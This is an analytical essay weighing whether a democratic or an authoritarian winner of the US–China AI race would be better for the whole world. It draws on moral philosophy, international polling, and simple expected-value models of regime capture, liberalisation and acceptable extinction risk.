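Much of the usual case that authoritarian control would be worse rests on loyalty to one's own country or culture. There is also an impartial case, but it is weaker. It depends mostly on how the country that controls advanced AI would treat the almost four-fifths of humanity who are neither American nor Chinese.

### Better for whom?

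Someone who says an American victory would be better may mean better for Americans, better by American values, or better for everyone. The comparative premise is true only if the victory would be much better for everyone.

An American lead would very probably be better for Americans, since hardly anyone wants a foreign power to have a decisive strategic advantage over them. But people in every other country can say the same about a lead by their own country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the view that nations should race in their own interest, which they set out as a two-player game. Each player gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In this game, China has exactly as much reason to race as the United States. There are no scores for anyone else, so the game gives a Kenyan, for example, no reason to support either side.

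A result that is better by American values may also be better for everyone, for example if free speech is good for people everywhere, but that claim needs an argument. The choice of values makes a big difference. OscarD, who judges a CCP-led future mainly by people's welfare, says it would look considerably worse to someone who valued diversity, democracy and human rights for their own sake.

Public statements that use the word "our" often don't distinguish between these claims. Panickssery collects several examples in *China Derangement Syndrome*. The investor Marc Andreessen wants to win so that "our way of life is not displaced by the much darker Chinese vision", and Sam Altman warns about countries that "don't share our values". It is unclear from either phrase what a Brazilian would gain. The American government's AI plan begins with a race for "global dominance", according to RAND's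 *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. Most Americans want their country to lead, but most also think its foreign policy ignores other countries' interests, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Now Say U.S. Foreign Policy Ignores the Interests of Other* (2026). Some of them presumably want to win without expecting everyone else to benefit.

Panickssery also separates three fears about a Chinese victory. The first is that China might conquer other countries, which would clearly be bad for the conquered. The second is that China might gain so much prestige that other countries copied its system instead of America's. That would mainly hurt the United States, unless the countries that copied China became worse places to live. The third is that China's government might become so secure that the United States could no longer hope to overthrow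 it, which would mainly hurt Chinese people who wanted a different government. Panickssery thinks people usually have conquest in mind and that the fear of it is unfounded.

People also change their reasons during an argument. In the forum discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, one participant says that people who prefer an American victory mostly expect it to bring a more valuable future, not a lower risk of losing control of AI. Another says they have seen a fair amount of "flip-flopping" between these two reasons.

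### May a country favour its own people?

In many moral theories, everyone's interests count equally. In 1793 the philosopher William Godwin imagined a fire in which you can save either a great benefactor of humanity or your mother. Godwin would have saved the benefactor, and asked what "magic" there was in the word "my". Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, retells the story and remarks that few people have accepted this answer calmly.

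The political theorist David Miller defends loyalty to compatriots. In *And Who is My Neighbour?*, he argues that moral responsibilities usually grow out of relationships. If a friend's car breaks down on the way to the airport, you ought to give him a lift, but you don't owe one to every stranger who asks. Miller thinks a nation is also a real community, even though most of its members never meet, because they share memories and want to go on living together. In *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* (2005), he adds that a relationship creates special duties only if it is valuable in itself and does not rest on injustice.

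*The justification of national partiality*, by Hurka, offers a reason to think that a relationship with 340 million strangers resembles friendship, though the resemblance is not obvious. People who have done good together, as a married couple or a nation may have, share a history that justifies extra concern for one another. Canadians, for example, built a public health system together. Compatriots are much less closely involved with one another than family members are, so their extra concern for one another should be weaker.

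Goodin thinks special duties only divide up the duties we have to everyone. A lifeguard must watch his own beach because rescues work better when somebody is responsible, not because the swimmers there matter more. On this view, an American president should normally look after Americans, but more general duties can override special ones. If a government persecutes its own people, outsiders regain some responsibility for them. So impartiality gives Americans a reason to care about the Uyghurs that loyalty to America does not.

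Even if Miller and Hurka are right, loyalty can't support the comparative premise. It gives Americans a reason to hope America wins and Chinese people an equally good reason to hope China does. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people escaped poverty together, which is the kind of shared history Hurka has in mind. The comparative premise is meant to be true whoever says it, so it needs reasons that a person from neither country could accept.

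### Favouring compatriots and endangering foreigners

A parent may spend money on her own child that would do more good elsewhere, but she may not endanger other children to get hers ahead. Miller makes a similar distinction for nations. He thinks we owe compatriots more help, but we owe everyone a duty not to harm them, which includes not exploiting them and not imposing political authority on them without their consent. A country that used AI to dominate the world would probably break that duty, however much it helped its own citizens.

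Goodin goes further and argues that in some respects a state must treat foreigners better than its own people. It may tax and conscript its citizens living abroad, but not foreigners living there. It may let a factory's fumes harm its citizens, but not people across the border. American law capped a nuclear company's liability for an accident at $560 million. If a reactor in Detroit had melted down and polluted Canada, international law would not have let the United States apply that cap to Canadians. By the same reasoning, Americans might vote to accept a risky AI programme and forgive the companies for any accidents, but they could not do so on behalf of Australians.

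Goodin takes these examples from international law, which may reflect what governments have found convenient as much as what is right. States also break such rules. But the reasoning behind the rules is plausible, because citizens usually share in the benefits of a risky project and have some say in it, while foreigners often bear only the risk.

Such risks are even harder to justify by loyalty when you count the people affected. Suppose a policy cuts every American's chance of dying in an AI disaster by one percentage point and raises everyone else's by the same amount. There are about 24 other people for every American, so the policy would cause about 24 expected deaths for each one it prevented. You could approve of it only if you valued an American life more than about 24 times as highly as any other.

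The best reply appeals to self-defence. A country under attack may sometimes put bystanders at risk, and if the authoritarian winner would oppress everyone, stopping it protects the bystanders too. But this reply assumes that an American victory would be much better for the rest of the world than an authoritarian one, which is the point in dispute.

Miller also thinks we should share benefits when we lose almost nothing by doing so, and that a country is ungenerous if it withholds a technical advance merely to preserve its relative advantage. This applies fairly clearly to a medical discovery, but not clearly to AI that a rival could use as a weapon, because a country might lose a great deal by sharing it.

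### Swapping the countries' names

One way to test for loyalty is to imagine the two countries' records swapped, so that the United States had put perhaps a million Muslims in camps and China had free elections and independent courts. Few people who defend the CCP by pointing to economic growth would accept growth as an excuse for American camps. The claim that China treats its own citizens worse therefore passes this test easily.

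The record abroad is different. According to The Asian Age (2026), global perceptions of the United States fell partly because its president repeatedly threatened to take control of Greenland, which belongs to a NATO ally, and because of the American and Israeli war against Iran. If a Chinese leader had done these things, people who believe authoritarian control of AI would be worse would surely cite them as proof of what an authoritarian state would do if it won the AI race.

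In 2025 the American government imposed financial sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court and on Francesca Albanese, a UN investigator who had criticised Israel's conduct in Gaza. In a discussion of the June 2026 forum post *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, its author asks whether AI could apply such sanctions automatically to anyone whose opinions the government disliked. If China could cut foreign critics off from their banks, people would probably call it digital totalitarianism.

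So the domestic half of the premise still holds after the swap, but the foreign half becomes much less certain, as one would expect if the difference between authoritarian and aggressive states matters. The test is hard to do honestly because anyone who knows the records also knows which country each one belongs to.

### Choosing without knowing your nationality

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both proposed judging a society as if you did not know who you would be in it. In Harsanyi's version you have an equal chance of being anyone, so you should choose whichever society has the higher average welfare. Here is how the choice might look with some invented scores:

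| Who you might be | Chance | Score if the United States wins | Score if China wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American | 4% | 80 | 40 |
| A Chinese person | 17% | 50 | 60 |
| Anyone else | 79% | 60 | 50 |
| **Average** | | **59.1** | **51.3** |

Americans lose 40 points if China wins and Chinese people gain only 10, but China has so many more people that the two effects almost cancel out, so the result depends on the rest of the world. If the rest of the world's scores under an American and a Chinese victory were swapped, a Chinese victory would come out ahead by about the same margin. The test therefore supports the premise only if an American winner would treat third countries better than a Chinese one would, and there is little evidence on that.

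Rawls would have you focus mainly on the worst position you might end up in. This supports the premise if an autocracy is more likely to create a persecuted minority with nowhere to flee. But Rawls did not apply this test to all the world's individuals. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagined representatives of whole peoples agreeing on rules, and he thought liberal peoples should tolerate some non-liberal societies that were peaceful and respected basic human rights. China would struggle to qualify because of its treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

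Someone who didn't know which person in the world they would be would probably prefer that neither the United States nor China dominated it, or would at least want a vote. In the thread *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one American favours an elected world parliament and predicts that quite a few Americans would support it as true to their country's ideals, while the CCP never would. The prediction about the CCP may be right, but American governments have so far refused even to join the International Criminal Court.

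### Asking people in other countries

*People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 42,151 adults in 36 countries between February and May 2026. In most countries, more people had a favourable view of China than of the United States. Only Israel, Japan, India, South Korea, the Philippines and Poland clearly preferred the United States. Canadians preferred China by 44% to 33%.

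The Democracy Perception Index, another large survey, had similar results. Its 2026 edition covered 94,000 people in 98 countries, and about 46,600 people in 85 countries rated other countries. Respondents named the United States as the greatest threat to the world more often than any country except Russia and Israel, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump, survey finds* (2026). The foundation that commissions the index is hardly anti-American, since a former NATO secretary general founded it. Its 2025 edition, with over 110,000 respondents, found that more countries viewed China positively than viewed the United States positively (Alliance of Democracies' *Global democracy poll shows US perception plummets around the world* (2025)).

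The United States does a little better on AI itself. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively.

| Survey | Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues, 20 countries | Favourable view of the country | 36% (58% in 2023) | 46% (32% in 2023) |
| Schulman and colleagues, 36 countries | Its government respects its people's personal freedoms | 39% | 26% |
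| Schulman and colleagues, 17 middle-income countries | It interferes in other countries a great deal or a fair amount | 75% | 45% |
| The Asian Age, reporting the 2026 index | Net view, from −100 to +100 | −16 | +7 |
| Pew Research Center, 25 countries | Trust it to regulate AI effectively | 37% | 27% |

The percentages are medians across countries, so Singapore counts as much as India, where 45% had a favourable view of the United States and 23% of China. Weighting countries by population would therefore favour the United States.

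Respondents seem to distinguish between how a government treats its citizens and how it behaves abroad. They rate the United States higher than China on freedom at home but much worse on interference in other countries. In the 17 middle-income countries, people were also more likely to say that China considers the interests of countries like theirs.

Many people would choose neither the United States nor China. The European Union was the most trusted regulator of AI in the 2025 survey, at 53%. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, respondents trusted AI models from their own country most, then Japanese models, with American ones just behind (The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*). China attracted both strong trust and strong distrust.

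These surveys are weak evidence of how either country would use absolute power, because respondents were judging governments that still have rivals, need trading partners and cannot do whatever they like. A country may be popular because it sells cheap cars and rarely uses military force, and still be dangerous once nobody can resist it. Views of the United States fell by 22 points in three years while its constitution stayed the same, so they reflect the current president at least as much as the kind of regime.

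How much people like a country also affects their answers to specific questions about it. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who disliked it, though few respondents had probably studied American AI policy. People in third countries also have loyalties and fears. Japan, India and the Philippines have territorial disputes with China, and Canada and Mexico have had trouble with Trump. All five prefer the more distant power. Lowy Institute's *Trust in China* (2026) shows how far opinion has moved even in an American ally: 28% of Australians trust China to act responsibly, only three points fewer than trust the United States.

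The polls are still useful against one careless argument, that everybody outside the autocracies obviously wants America to win.

### Would a Chinese version of the argument persuade us?

A Chinese official could sincerely argue that a world under American AI would be terrible. In February 2023 China's foreign ministry published *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, which lists American wars, coups, sanctions and surveillance of foreigners. Much of the list is accurate. The official might also cite Amodei's hope that democracies could turn an AI lead into an "eternal 1991" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). Americans remember 1991 as the peaceful end of the Cold War, but Chinese leaders remember it as the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power and its country broke up.

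Chinese officials usually describe their own aims in impartial terms. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system, and opposes forming exclusive groups to hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become a game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. These principles would suit China's interests while the United States restricts its supply of chips, just as talk of a free world suits American interests while the United States leads in AI.

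The philosopher Zhao Tingyang offers a more ambitious Chinese view. He revives the ancient idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", and argues that politics should start from the interests of the whole world, with no country treated as an outsider. Critics such as the political scientist William Callahan suspect that this would put China at the centre of a new hierarchy. Zhao's idea resembles the American belief that liberal democracy is the natural end point of history, since each presents an order from its proponents' own tradition as universal.

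Other Chinese experts emphasise dangers that both countries share. In 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, met in Beijing and called for red lines, such as one against AI that substantially helps anyone design weapons of mass destruction. In 2025 Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, complained in Paris that bad relations between the two countries were making it harder to manage the risks.

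People with ties to both sides also disagree. One participant in these online debates, a Hong Kong Chinese person now living in Britain, had friends and relatives both for and against the protests of 2014 and 2019. They see a greater risk of ethnic nationalism in China, but think that if America collapsed into ethnic nationalism, which is less likely, the result could be worse. Another contributor to the thread on CCP and American AGI expects the CCP to share AI's wealth more equally. Someone replied that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and tells young people to endure hardship. An American in the same thread said that "America First" is controversial among American intellectuals, but that people he spoke to in China were puzzled that a country would have any other policy.

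To reject the Chinese official's argument, we need a reason that does not amount to "but they are Chinese". Appeals to national survival or sincerity fail, because both sides can make them equally well. The ability to remove bad rulers is a better reason, since people anywhere could check which country has it and would have cause to want it, although foreigners can't remove an American president either.

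An American professor risks little by publishing an article arguing that a CCP victory would be no worse, but a Chinese professor who argued publicly that the party must not control advanced AI could lose his job or his freedom. Agreement among Chinese scholars that the party means well is therefore weak evidence that it does.

### Who gains from the premise?

American AI companies have cited competition with China to argue for different policies, each of which suited the company proposing it. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America will lead only if the rest of the world, including China, builds on American hardware. Meta argued in 2024 that releasing its models openly would help the United States compete. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI said rules on copyrighted training material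 would damage America's chances against China. They also quote the website of Andreessen's investment firm, which has invested in many AI companies, as calling Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk of AI".

Governments also gain from a foreign threat, which helps officials get larger budgets and put off regulation, and the CCP uses American hostility in much the same way. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* says it makes sense for people in power and investors in the labs to want America to win, but asks what the rest of us would gain. Its author had accepted without examination that China must not win, and still feels strongly about it, but attributes some of that feeling to growing up with Western media.

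Someone with a stake in a claim can still be right, but we learn less from hearing them assert it. Suppose you think the premise is as likely to be true as false, and that an American AI company would assert it 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Hearing the company assert it should raise your confidence only from 50% to 54%. But others can check the evidence the company offers, and what happened in Xinjiang is the same whether or not Anthropic gains from mentioning it.

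People are more believable when they act against their own interests. In September 2025 Anthropic gave up revenue when it stopped selling its services to companies with majority Chinese ownership. This is some evidence that it believes what it says, though the ban also kept its models away from competitors.

The physicist Leo Szilard was far from impartial about Nazi Germany. He was Jewish and had fled Berlin in 1933, and in 1939 he helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Szilard was right that a Nazi victory would be far worse for the world than an American one. But by late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb.

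## How much long-run value depends on which regime wins?

The answer depends mainly on how likely each kind of winner is to stay the way it started, and on how much worse a permanent dictatorship would be than a society that can still change. With the illustrative numbers below, a democratic winner is better than an authoritarian one by 18% of the value of the best achievable future. Other defensible numbers give 6% to 60%, so the calculation is more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for estimating the difference.

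### A scale and a formula

On a scale where extinction scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 1, a future worse than extinction, such as one full of torture, scores below 0. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses gambles to define scores like these. A future scores 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin flip between the best achievable future and extinction. A future scores −5 if extinction is exactly as good as a gamble with a five in six chance of the best achievable future and a one in six chance of the future being scored.

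Suppose every lasting outcome is either open or closed. In an open future, people can still replace their rulers, argue about what is right and change course. In a closed one, a ruler or small group holds power permanently. Let v(open) and v(closed) be the scores of the two outcomes, c the chance that somebody captures a democratic winner, and l the chance that an authoritarian winner liberalises. As before, V<sub>D</sub> and V<sub>A</sub> are the values of a democratic and an authoritarian winner that keeps control of its AI:

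V<sub>D</sub> = (1 − c) × v(open) + c × v(closed)

V<sub>A</sub> = l × v(open) + (1 − l) × v(closed)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the difference:

V<sub>D</sub> − V<sub>A</sub> = (1 − c − l) × (v(open) − v(closed))

Suppose, for illustration, that an open future scores 0.5 and a closed one 0.2, and that a democratic winner has a 30% chance of capture and an authoritarian winner a 10% chance of liberalisation. The democratic winner is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the authoritarian winner 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23. The difference is 0.18, which is smaller than the 0.30 gap between an open and a closed future.

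The formula gives a captured democracy the same value as a regime that was a dictatorship from the start. It also leaves out the possibility of a democracy that holds fair elections at home but rules everyone else forever. The value of that future might be closer to v(closed) than to v(open).

### Changing the numbers

Each row below changes one number in the example and leaves the others alone.

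| Change | Democratic winner | Authoritarian winner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Chance of capture is 10% | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Chance of capture is 60% | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Chance of liberalisation is 0% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Chance of liberalisation is 40% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Open future scores 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Open future scores 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
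| Closed future scores 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Closed future scores 0 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Closed future scores −0.5 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.60 |

Raising the chance that a democratic winner is captured by one percentage point reduces the difference in expected value as much as raising the chance that an authoritarian winner liberalises by one point. If the two chances add up to more than 100%, an authoritarian win has the higher expected value. That would require, for example, a 60% chance of capture and a 50% chance of liberalisation. This combination is unlikely, because technology that made it easy to capture a democracy would probably also help existing dictators stay in power.

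Protecting a democracy from capture can do as much good as helping it win. Suppose the democratic side has a 70% chance of winning. Cutting its risk of capture from 30% to 20% raises V<sub>D</sub> by 0.03, which is worth 0.021 after allowing for the chance that it loses. Raising the democratic side's chance of winning would have to add about 12 percentage points to achieve the same gain.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

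A small chance of a terrible future can substantially widen the gap between the two regimes. Suppose an authoritarian winner is two percentage points more likely than a democratic one to produce a future worth −5, perhaps because a cruel or fanatical ruler wants to punish people forever. If those two points would otherwise have gone to an ordinary closed future worth 0.2, the expected loss is 0.02 × 5.2, or about 0.10. That lowers the authoritarian winner's value from 0.23 to about 0.13 and raises the difference between the regimes from 0.18 to about 0.28.

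The gap of two percentage points in the chance of a terrible future is a guess, because nobody can measure so small a difference in the chance of something that has never happened. If the terrible future were more likely under a democratic winner by the same margin, the difference in value between the regimes would fall to under 0.08. The score of −5 for that future is also a guess. A score of −50 would add about 1.0 to the difference, which equals the full difference between extinction and the best achievable future.

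### How much extinction risk could the difference justify?

People who think an authoritarian victory would be terrible sometimes conclude that almost any risk is worth taking to prevent one. We can use the example to check this if we assume that extinction scores exactly 0, that an action affects only who wins and whether humanity survives, and that only expected value counts.

If an authoritarian regime is otherwise certain to win, an action that ensures a democratic regime wins instead, but adds a risk x of extinction, is worth (1 − x) × 0.41. Not acting is worth 0.23. The two values are equal when x = 1 − 0.23 / 0.41, or about 44%.

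No real policy could do that. Suppose instead that an action raises the democratic side's chance of winning from 70% to 85%:

- Without the action: 0.70 × 0.41 + 0.30 × 0.23 = 0.356
- With the action, if humanity survives: 0.85 × 0.41 + 0.15 × 0.23 = 0.383

The most extinction risk the action could justify adding is 1 − 0.356 / 0.383, or about 7%. This is so much lower because the action changes the winner in only 15% of cases, while the added risk applies in all of them. Raising the democratic side's chance by one percentage point would justify only about 0.5% of added risk.

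If humanity already faced a 20% risk of extinction for other reasons, the 7% would apply only to the 80% chance that it would otherwise survive, so the action could add about 5.6 percentage points to the total risk.

| Assumption | Limit for a certain switch | Limit for a rise from 70% to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 44% | 7% |
| Closed future scores 0.4 | 13% | 2% |
| Future worth −5 is two points likelier under an authoritarian winner | 69% | 12% |
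| Closed future scores −0.5 | No limit | 82% |
| Action also raises the chance of capture from 30% to 40% | 39% | 0.4% |

The last row is the most relevant to a race, because Katzke and Futerman expect a race to concentrate power inside the country that wins it. If a race raised the risk of capture by even ten percentage points, that would cancel nearly all of what the democratic side gained by being more likely to win.

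The row above it depends on the strong assumption that a typical closed future would be clearly worse than no future at all. Someone who believes that should accept almost any risk to prevent an authoritarian victory. But they should also be very afraid of capture, which would lead to the same kind of future.

These limits are the most that the difference in value could justify, and other moral reasons could lower them. Extinction would kill everyone alive, most of whom would have had no say in the decision. MacAskill accepts that a gamble can have the better expected outcome and still be wrong to take on other people's behalf.

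### What people who have considered the question think

OscarD gives no scores, but the reasoning fits the formula. OscarD tentatively expects people to live fairly well under a CCP with superintelligence, partly because central planning might stop causing disasters like the Great Leap Forward if a superintelligence did the planning. Another reason is that minorities would be a tiny share of the trillions of people who might live in the future, because the state would have assimilated them, perhaps brutally, or left them out when it settled space. This second reason is disturbing, since it makes the closed future look better partly because few of the likely victims would be left.

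OscarD still prefers an American lead, because the CCP would probably make less moral progress. The gap between a "pretty good" future and an excellent one could be enormous if civilisation spread across the universe. On this view, v(closed) would be high compared with life today but low compared with what is possible. But many open futures would also be only pretty good. If v(open) were 0.12 and v(closed) 0.10, the difference between the two winners would be only about 0.01. OscarD's argument therefore depends on open societies actually making further moral progress, not just having the freedom to make it.

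Wei Dai, a cryptographer known for an early proposal for digital money, replied under OscarD's post that he was torn and might slightly prefer a future under the CCP, despite his family's history with the party. Dai doubts that the Western model of government would survive advanced AI, wherever the transition began. Power might become concentrated, or groups might leave to found space colonies with vast computing power and their own rules. Some of those groups might believe that certain thoughts deserve eternal punishment. Dai considers this belief much more common in the West, although the survey by Althaus and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that.

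Dai's worry about colonies is a good reason not to assume that openness is always better. A society that lets every group do as it likes may let one torture its members, and a single world government could prevent that if it wanted to. He still thinks both futures, including a CCP victory, would be extremely risky if the change came soon.

MacAskill estimates how good the future will be, though he does not compare regimes. He puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80% and the value of the future, if we survive, below 10% of the best achievable. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing every risk to survival would raise the future's expected value by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, where 1 is the best achievable. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would raise it by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much. An increase from 10% to 12.5% in the future's value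 if we survive would add as much as removing all the risk.

His estimate is low because he thinks a rich and happy society could lose most of the possible value without noticing. He imagines a hundred billion people who are free, peaceful and wonderfully happy. They might still settle only one solar system, mistreat digital minds, or pursue the wrong idea of what makes a life go well. He treats the value of the future as the product of many such factors, so one serious mistake can make the total very small.

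Multiplying the factors also magnifies small differences between regimes. If there are ten factors, a society that achieves 80% on each ends up with 11% of the best achievable value, and one that achieves 70% ends up with 3%. But multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 can never give a negative result, so this way of thinking leaves out futures worse than extinction.

If MacAskill is right, the scores in the original example are too high. Suppose an open future scores 0.12 and a closed one 0.02, with the same chances of capture and liberalisation. The winners are then worth 0.09 and 0.03. The difference between them falls from 0.18 to 0.06, but the limits on acceptable extinction risk rise to 67% for a certain switch and 11% for the rise from 70% to 85%, because they depend on the ratio between the winners' values. Someone who is pessimistic about every future can therefore see less absolute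 value at stake in who wins and still accept more extinction risk to influence the outcome.

Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic about open societies. They argue that people who see only a narrow path to a good future underestimate the institutions that have kept liberal societies going despite earlier predictions of crisis. If they are right, c should be lower and v(open) higher than pessimists assume, and both would increase the difference. But those institutions have never faced machines that could replace soldiers and voters' labour, so their past success is weaker evidence about capture than about ordinary crises.

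### How many people share power?

The number of people who hold power might affect the value of the future even if rulers were no worse than anyone else. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* explores this with a simple model in which powerful people bid for the resources of space after AI has transformed the economy. Most of them care about the Milky Way and have little use for distant galaxies. A few altruists want to fill those galaxies with flourishing beings of many kinds, and a few rivals want them for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves. The future's score is the altruists' share of what these two groups buy.

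If one person in 10,000 is an altruist and one in 10,000 is a rival, the model gives these results:

| People who share power | Chance of including at least one altruist or rival | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.0001 |
| 7 | 0.14% | 0.0007 |
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 86% | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 0.50 |

On these assumptions, a dictator and a seven-member committee would both waste nearly all the possible value, while a large electorate would achieve half of it. But the result depends heavily on how rare altruists are, and Forethought puts their frequency anywhere from one in four to one in a million. If one in four people were altruists, a lone ruler would have a 25% chance of being one, and sharing power would matter much less.

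Sharing power among more people also raises the chance of including somebody who would destroy everything. When Forethought added such people to the model, adding powerholders beyond about 10,000 did more harm than good. From all its models together, Forethought estimates that the best number is between 10,000 and a million, but suspects the true number is higher. It also assumes that powerful people differ as much as randomly chosen people do, which is unlikely to be true of a ruling party or the staff of one company.

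The model counts the people who make decisions, so a democracy has an advantage only if many people make them. If American voters let one president decide what to do with the rest of the galaxy, the model would count only one person.

Sharing power may also help with things that everybody values a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) imagines a world with $100 trillion to spend, in which everyone cares far more about personal projects than about a shared good, such as new civilisations full of happy people. A single ruler spends nothing on the shared good. Ten billion people with equal shares, acting separately, also spend nothing on it, since each gains more from a personal project. But if they agree to tax themselves, each dollar a person pays brings in ten billion dollars for the shared good, and they spend $99 trillion on it.

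This is an argument for sharing power broadly under a government that can collect taxes, which is roughly what a democracy is, and against a world of millions of independent colonies. Forethought warns that the result does not hold for every kind of preference. If people always spent a fixed share of their money on shared goods, coordination would not make them spend more. What people agree on also matters, because they would fund a shared taste for cruelty in the same way.

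A dictator might fund shared goods too if he accepted an unusual theory of decision-making, on which his own choice is evidence about what similar minds elsewhere in the universe will choose. By spending on something they all value, he would learn that many of them were probably doing the same. Relying on a dictator to find this convincing would be rash.

### A future divided between regimes

Several powers might each keep part of the future, instead of one winner controlling everything as assumed so far. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which a totalitarian government entrenches itself in one large country. The government could buy, copy or steal the necessary technology instead of inventing it. The organisation suggests that this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

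We can crudely guess the autocracies' share by projecting today's world economy forward. China alone produces about 17% of world output at market exchange rates, and all autocracies together produce roughly 20 to 25%. If autocracies kept 25% of the future and each part had the value from the original example, the whole would be worth 0.25 × 0.23 + 0.75 × 0.41 = 0.365. That is only 0.045 less than if a democracy controlled everything. The guess assumes that no autocracy ever reforms for reasons outside the example, that no democracy becomes an autocracy, and that shares of output today are a rough guide to shares of space later.

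Because the future can be divided, the United States and China could make a deal. Suppose they agreed to develop AI together and divide space by population, with China getting 17% and democracies the rest. The result would be worth 0.83 × 0.41 + 0.17 × 0.23 = 0.379, while an 85% chance of total democratic victory is worth 0.383. So the deal would be better if trying to win everything added more than about 1% to the risk of extinction. That conclusion depends on both sides keeping the deal for a very long time, and on China not using its share to conquer the rest.

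Many people would find such a deal repugnant even if the arithmetic favoured it. Seventeen per cent of the reachable universe could hold vastly more people than have ever lived, and the deal would give a dictator power over all of them. Even if most of their lives were good, none of them could leave or object without his permission. The deal could reduce this danger by banning torture, guaranteeing a right to emigrate, or expiring after a fixed period unless both sides renewed it. But a secure ruler might reject the first two conditions, and by the time the deal expired, either side could be impossible to dislodge.

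Division also affects the worst outcomes. If an autocracy controlled a quarter of the future and its share had an average value of −5, it would subtract 1.25 from the total, more than the other three-quarters could add at their best. People who worry mostly about extreme suffering should therefore care about small autocracies too.

Several independent powers could also threaten one another. In Forethought's example, Alice does not care about animals but knows that Bob does, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. A ruler who cared nothing for digital minds could threaten a democracy in the same way. Even if few such threats were carried out, the suffering could outweigh much of the good in the future. A single world government would have no rival to threaten, but if it went wrong, no independent power would be left to do better.

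### How ethical views change the answer

People who agree on every fact could still disagree about the scores, for example because they may weigh suffering differently. In unpublished work, MacAskill estimates that bad things should count 4 to 10 times as much as good things. Suppose a closed future contains 0.3 of good and 0.1 of bad, while an open one contains 0.52 of good and 0.02 of bad. With equal weights they score 0.2 and 0.5, as before. If bad things count five times as much, they score −0.2 and 0.42. The difference between an authoritarian and a democratic winner then doubles to 0.37, and an authoritarian winner becomes worse than extinction.

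This happens only because the closed future in this example contains more suffering. If the open future contained just as much, perhaps because free people farmed animals or exploited digital minds on a huge scale, it would have 0.6 of good and 0.1 of bad, and its score would fall to 0.1. The difference between the winners would stay at 0.18, and even a democratic winner would be barely better than extinction. Giving suffering more weight therefore favours democracy only if democracies would cause less of it. MacAskill still suspects that making good futures better is usually the more promising work, partly because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than deliberate harm.

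The answer also depends on views about population. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, a galaxy full of happy people could be billions of times better than a single happy solar system. An ambitious dictator might settle more galaxies than a contented democracy would. Free people do not always choose what is best on this view. Forethought points out that if American fertility had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have more than a billion people, so on the total view small families may have been a great loss.

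Critical-level views count a life as a gain only if its wellbeing is above some positive threshold. Suppose a ruler creates a trillion dull but bearable lives, each with 3 units of wellbeing. The total view counts this as a gain of 3 trillion units, while a critical-level view with a threshold of 5 counts it as a loss of 2 trillion. A regime that valued population size or obedience more than the quality of people's lives could therefore be excellent on the total view and disastrous on a critical-level view.

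Some people care only about those who are alive now or who will exist whatever we do. For them, extinction is terrible because it would kill eight billion people, not because it would prevent trillions of lives. Suppose these people's remaining lives would be worth 0.8 under a democratic winner and 0.6 under an authoritarian one, with death at 0. Raising the democratic side's chance from 70% to 85% would then justify adding only about a 4% risk of extinction, compared with 7% in the original example. The acceptable added risk would be even lower for those who expected life under an authoritarian winner to be much like life in an ordinary middle-income country.

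Discounting means giving future welfare less weight just because it comes later. At 1% a year, everything more than a century from now gets about 37% of the total weight, and everything after a thousand years gets about 0.004%. It would then hardly matter whether a regime lasted a thousand years or a billion. The case for a democratic winner would have to rely on how it treated people in the first century or two, the period for which historical evidence is also most useful.

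Discounting also makes late capture less serious. If a democracy had a 30% chance of capture and any capture came after 200 years, only about 13% of the total weight would fall on the time afterwards. The effect would be about the same as that of a 4% chance of immediate capture, and the difference between the winners would rise from 0.18 to about 0.26. Late liberalisation would count for less in the same way. Most philosophers who work on the long-term future reject such discounting, since it implies that suffering matters less merely because it happens later.

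### How far can anyone trust these numbers?

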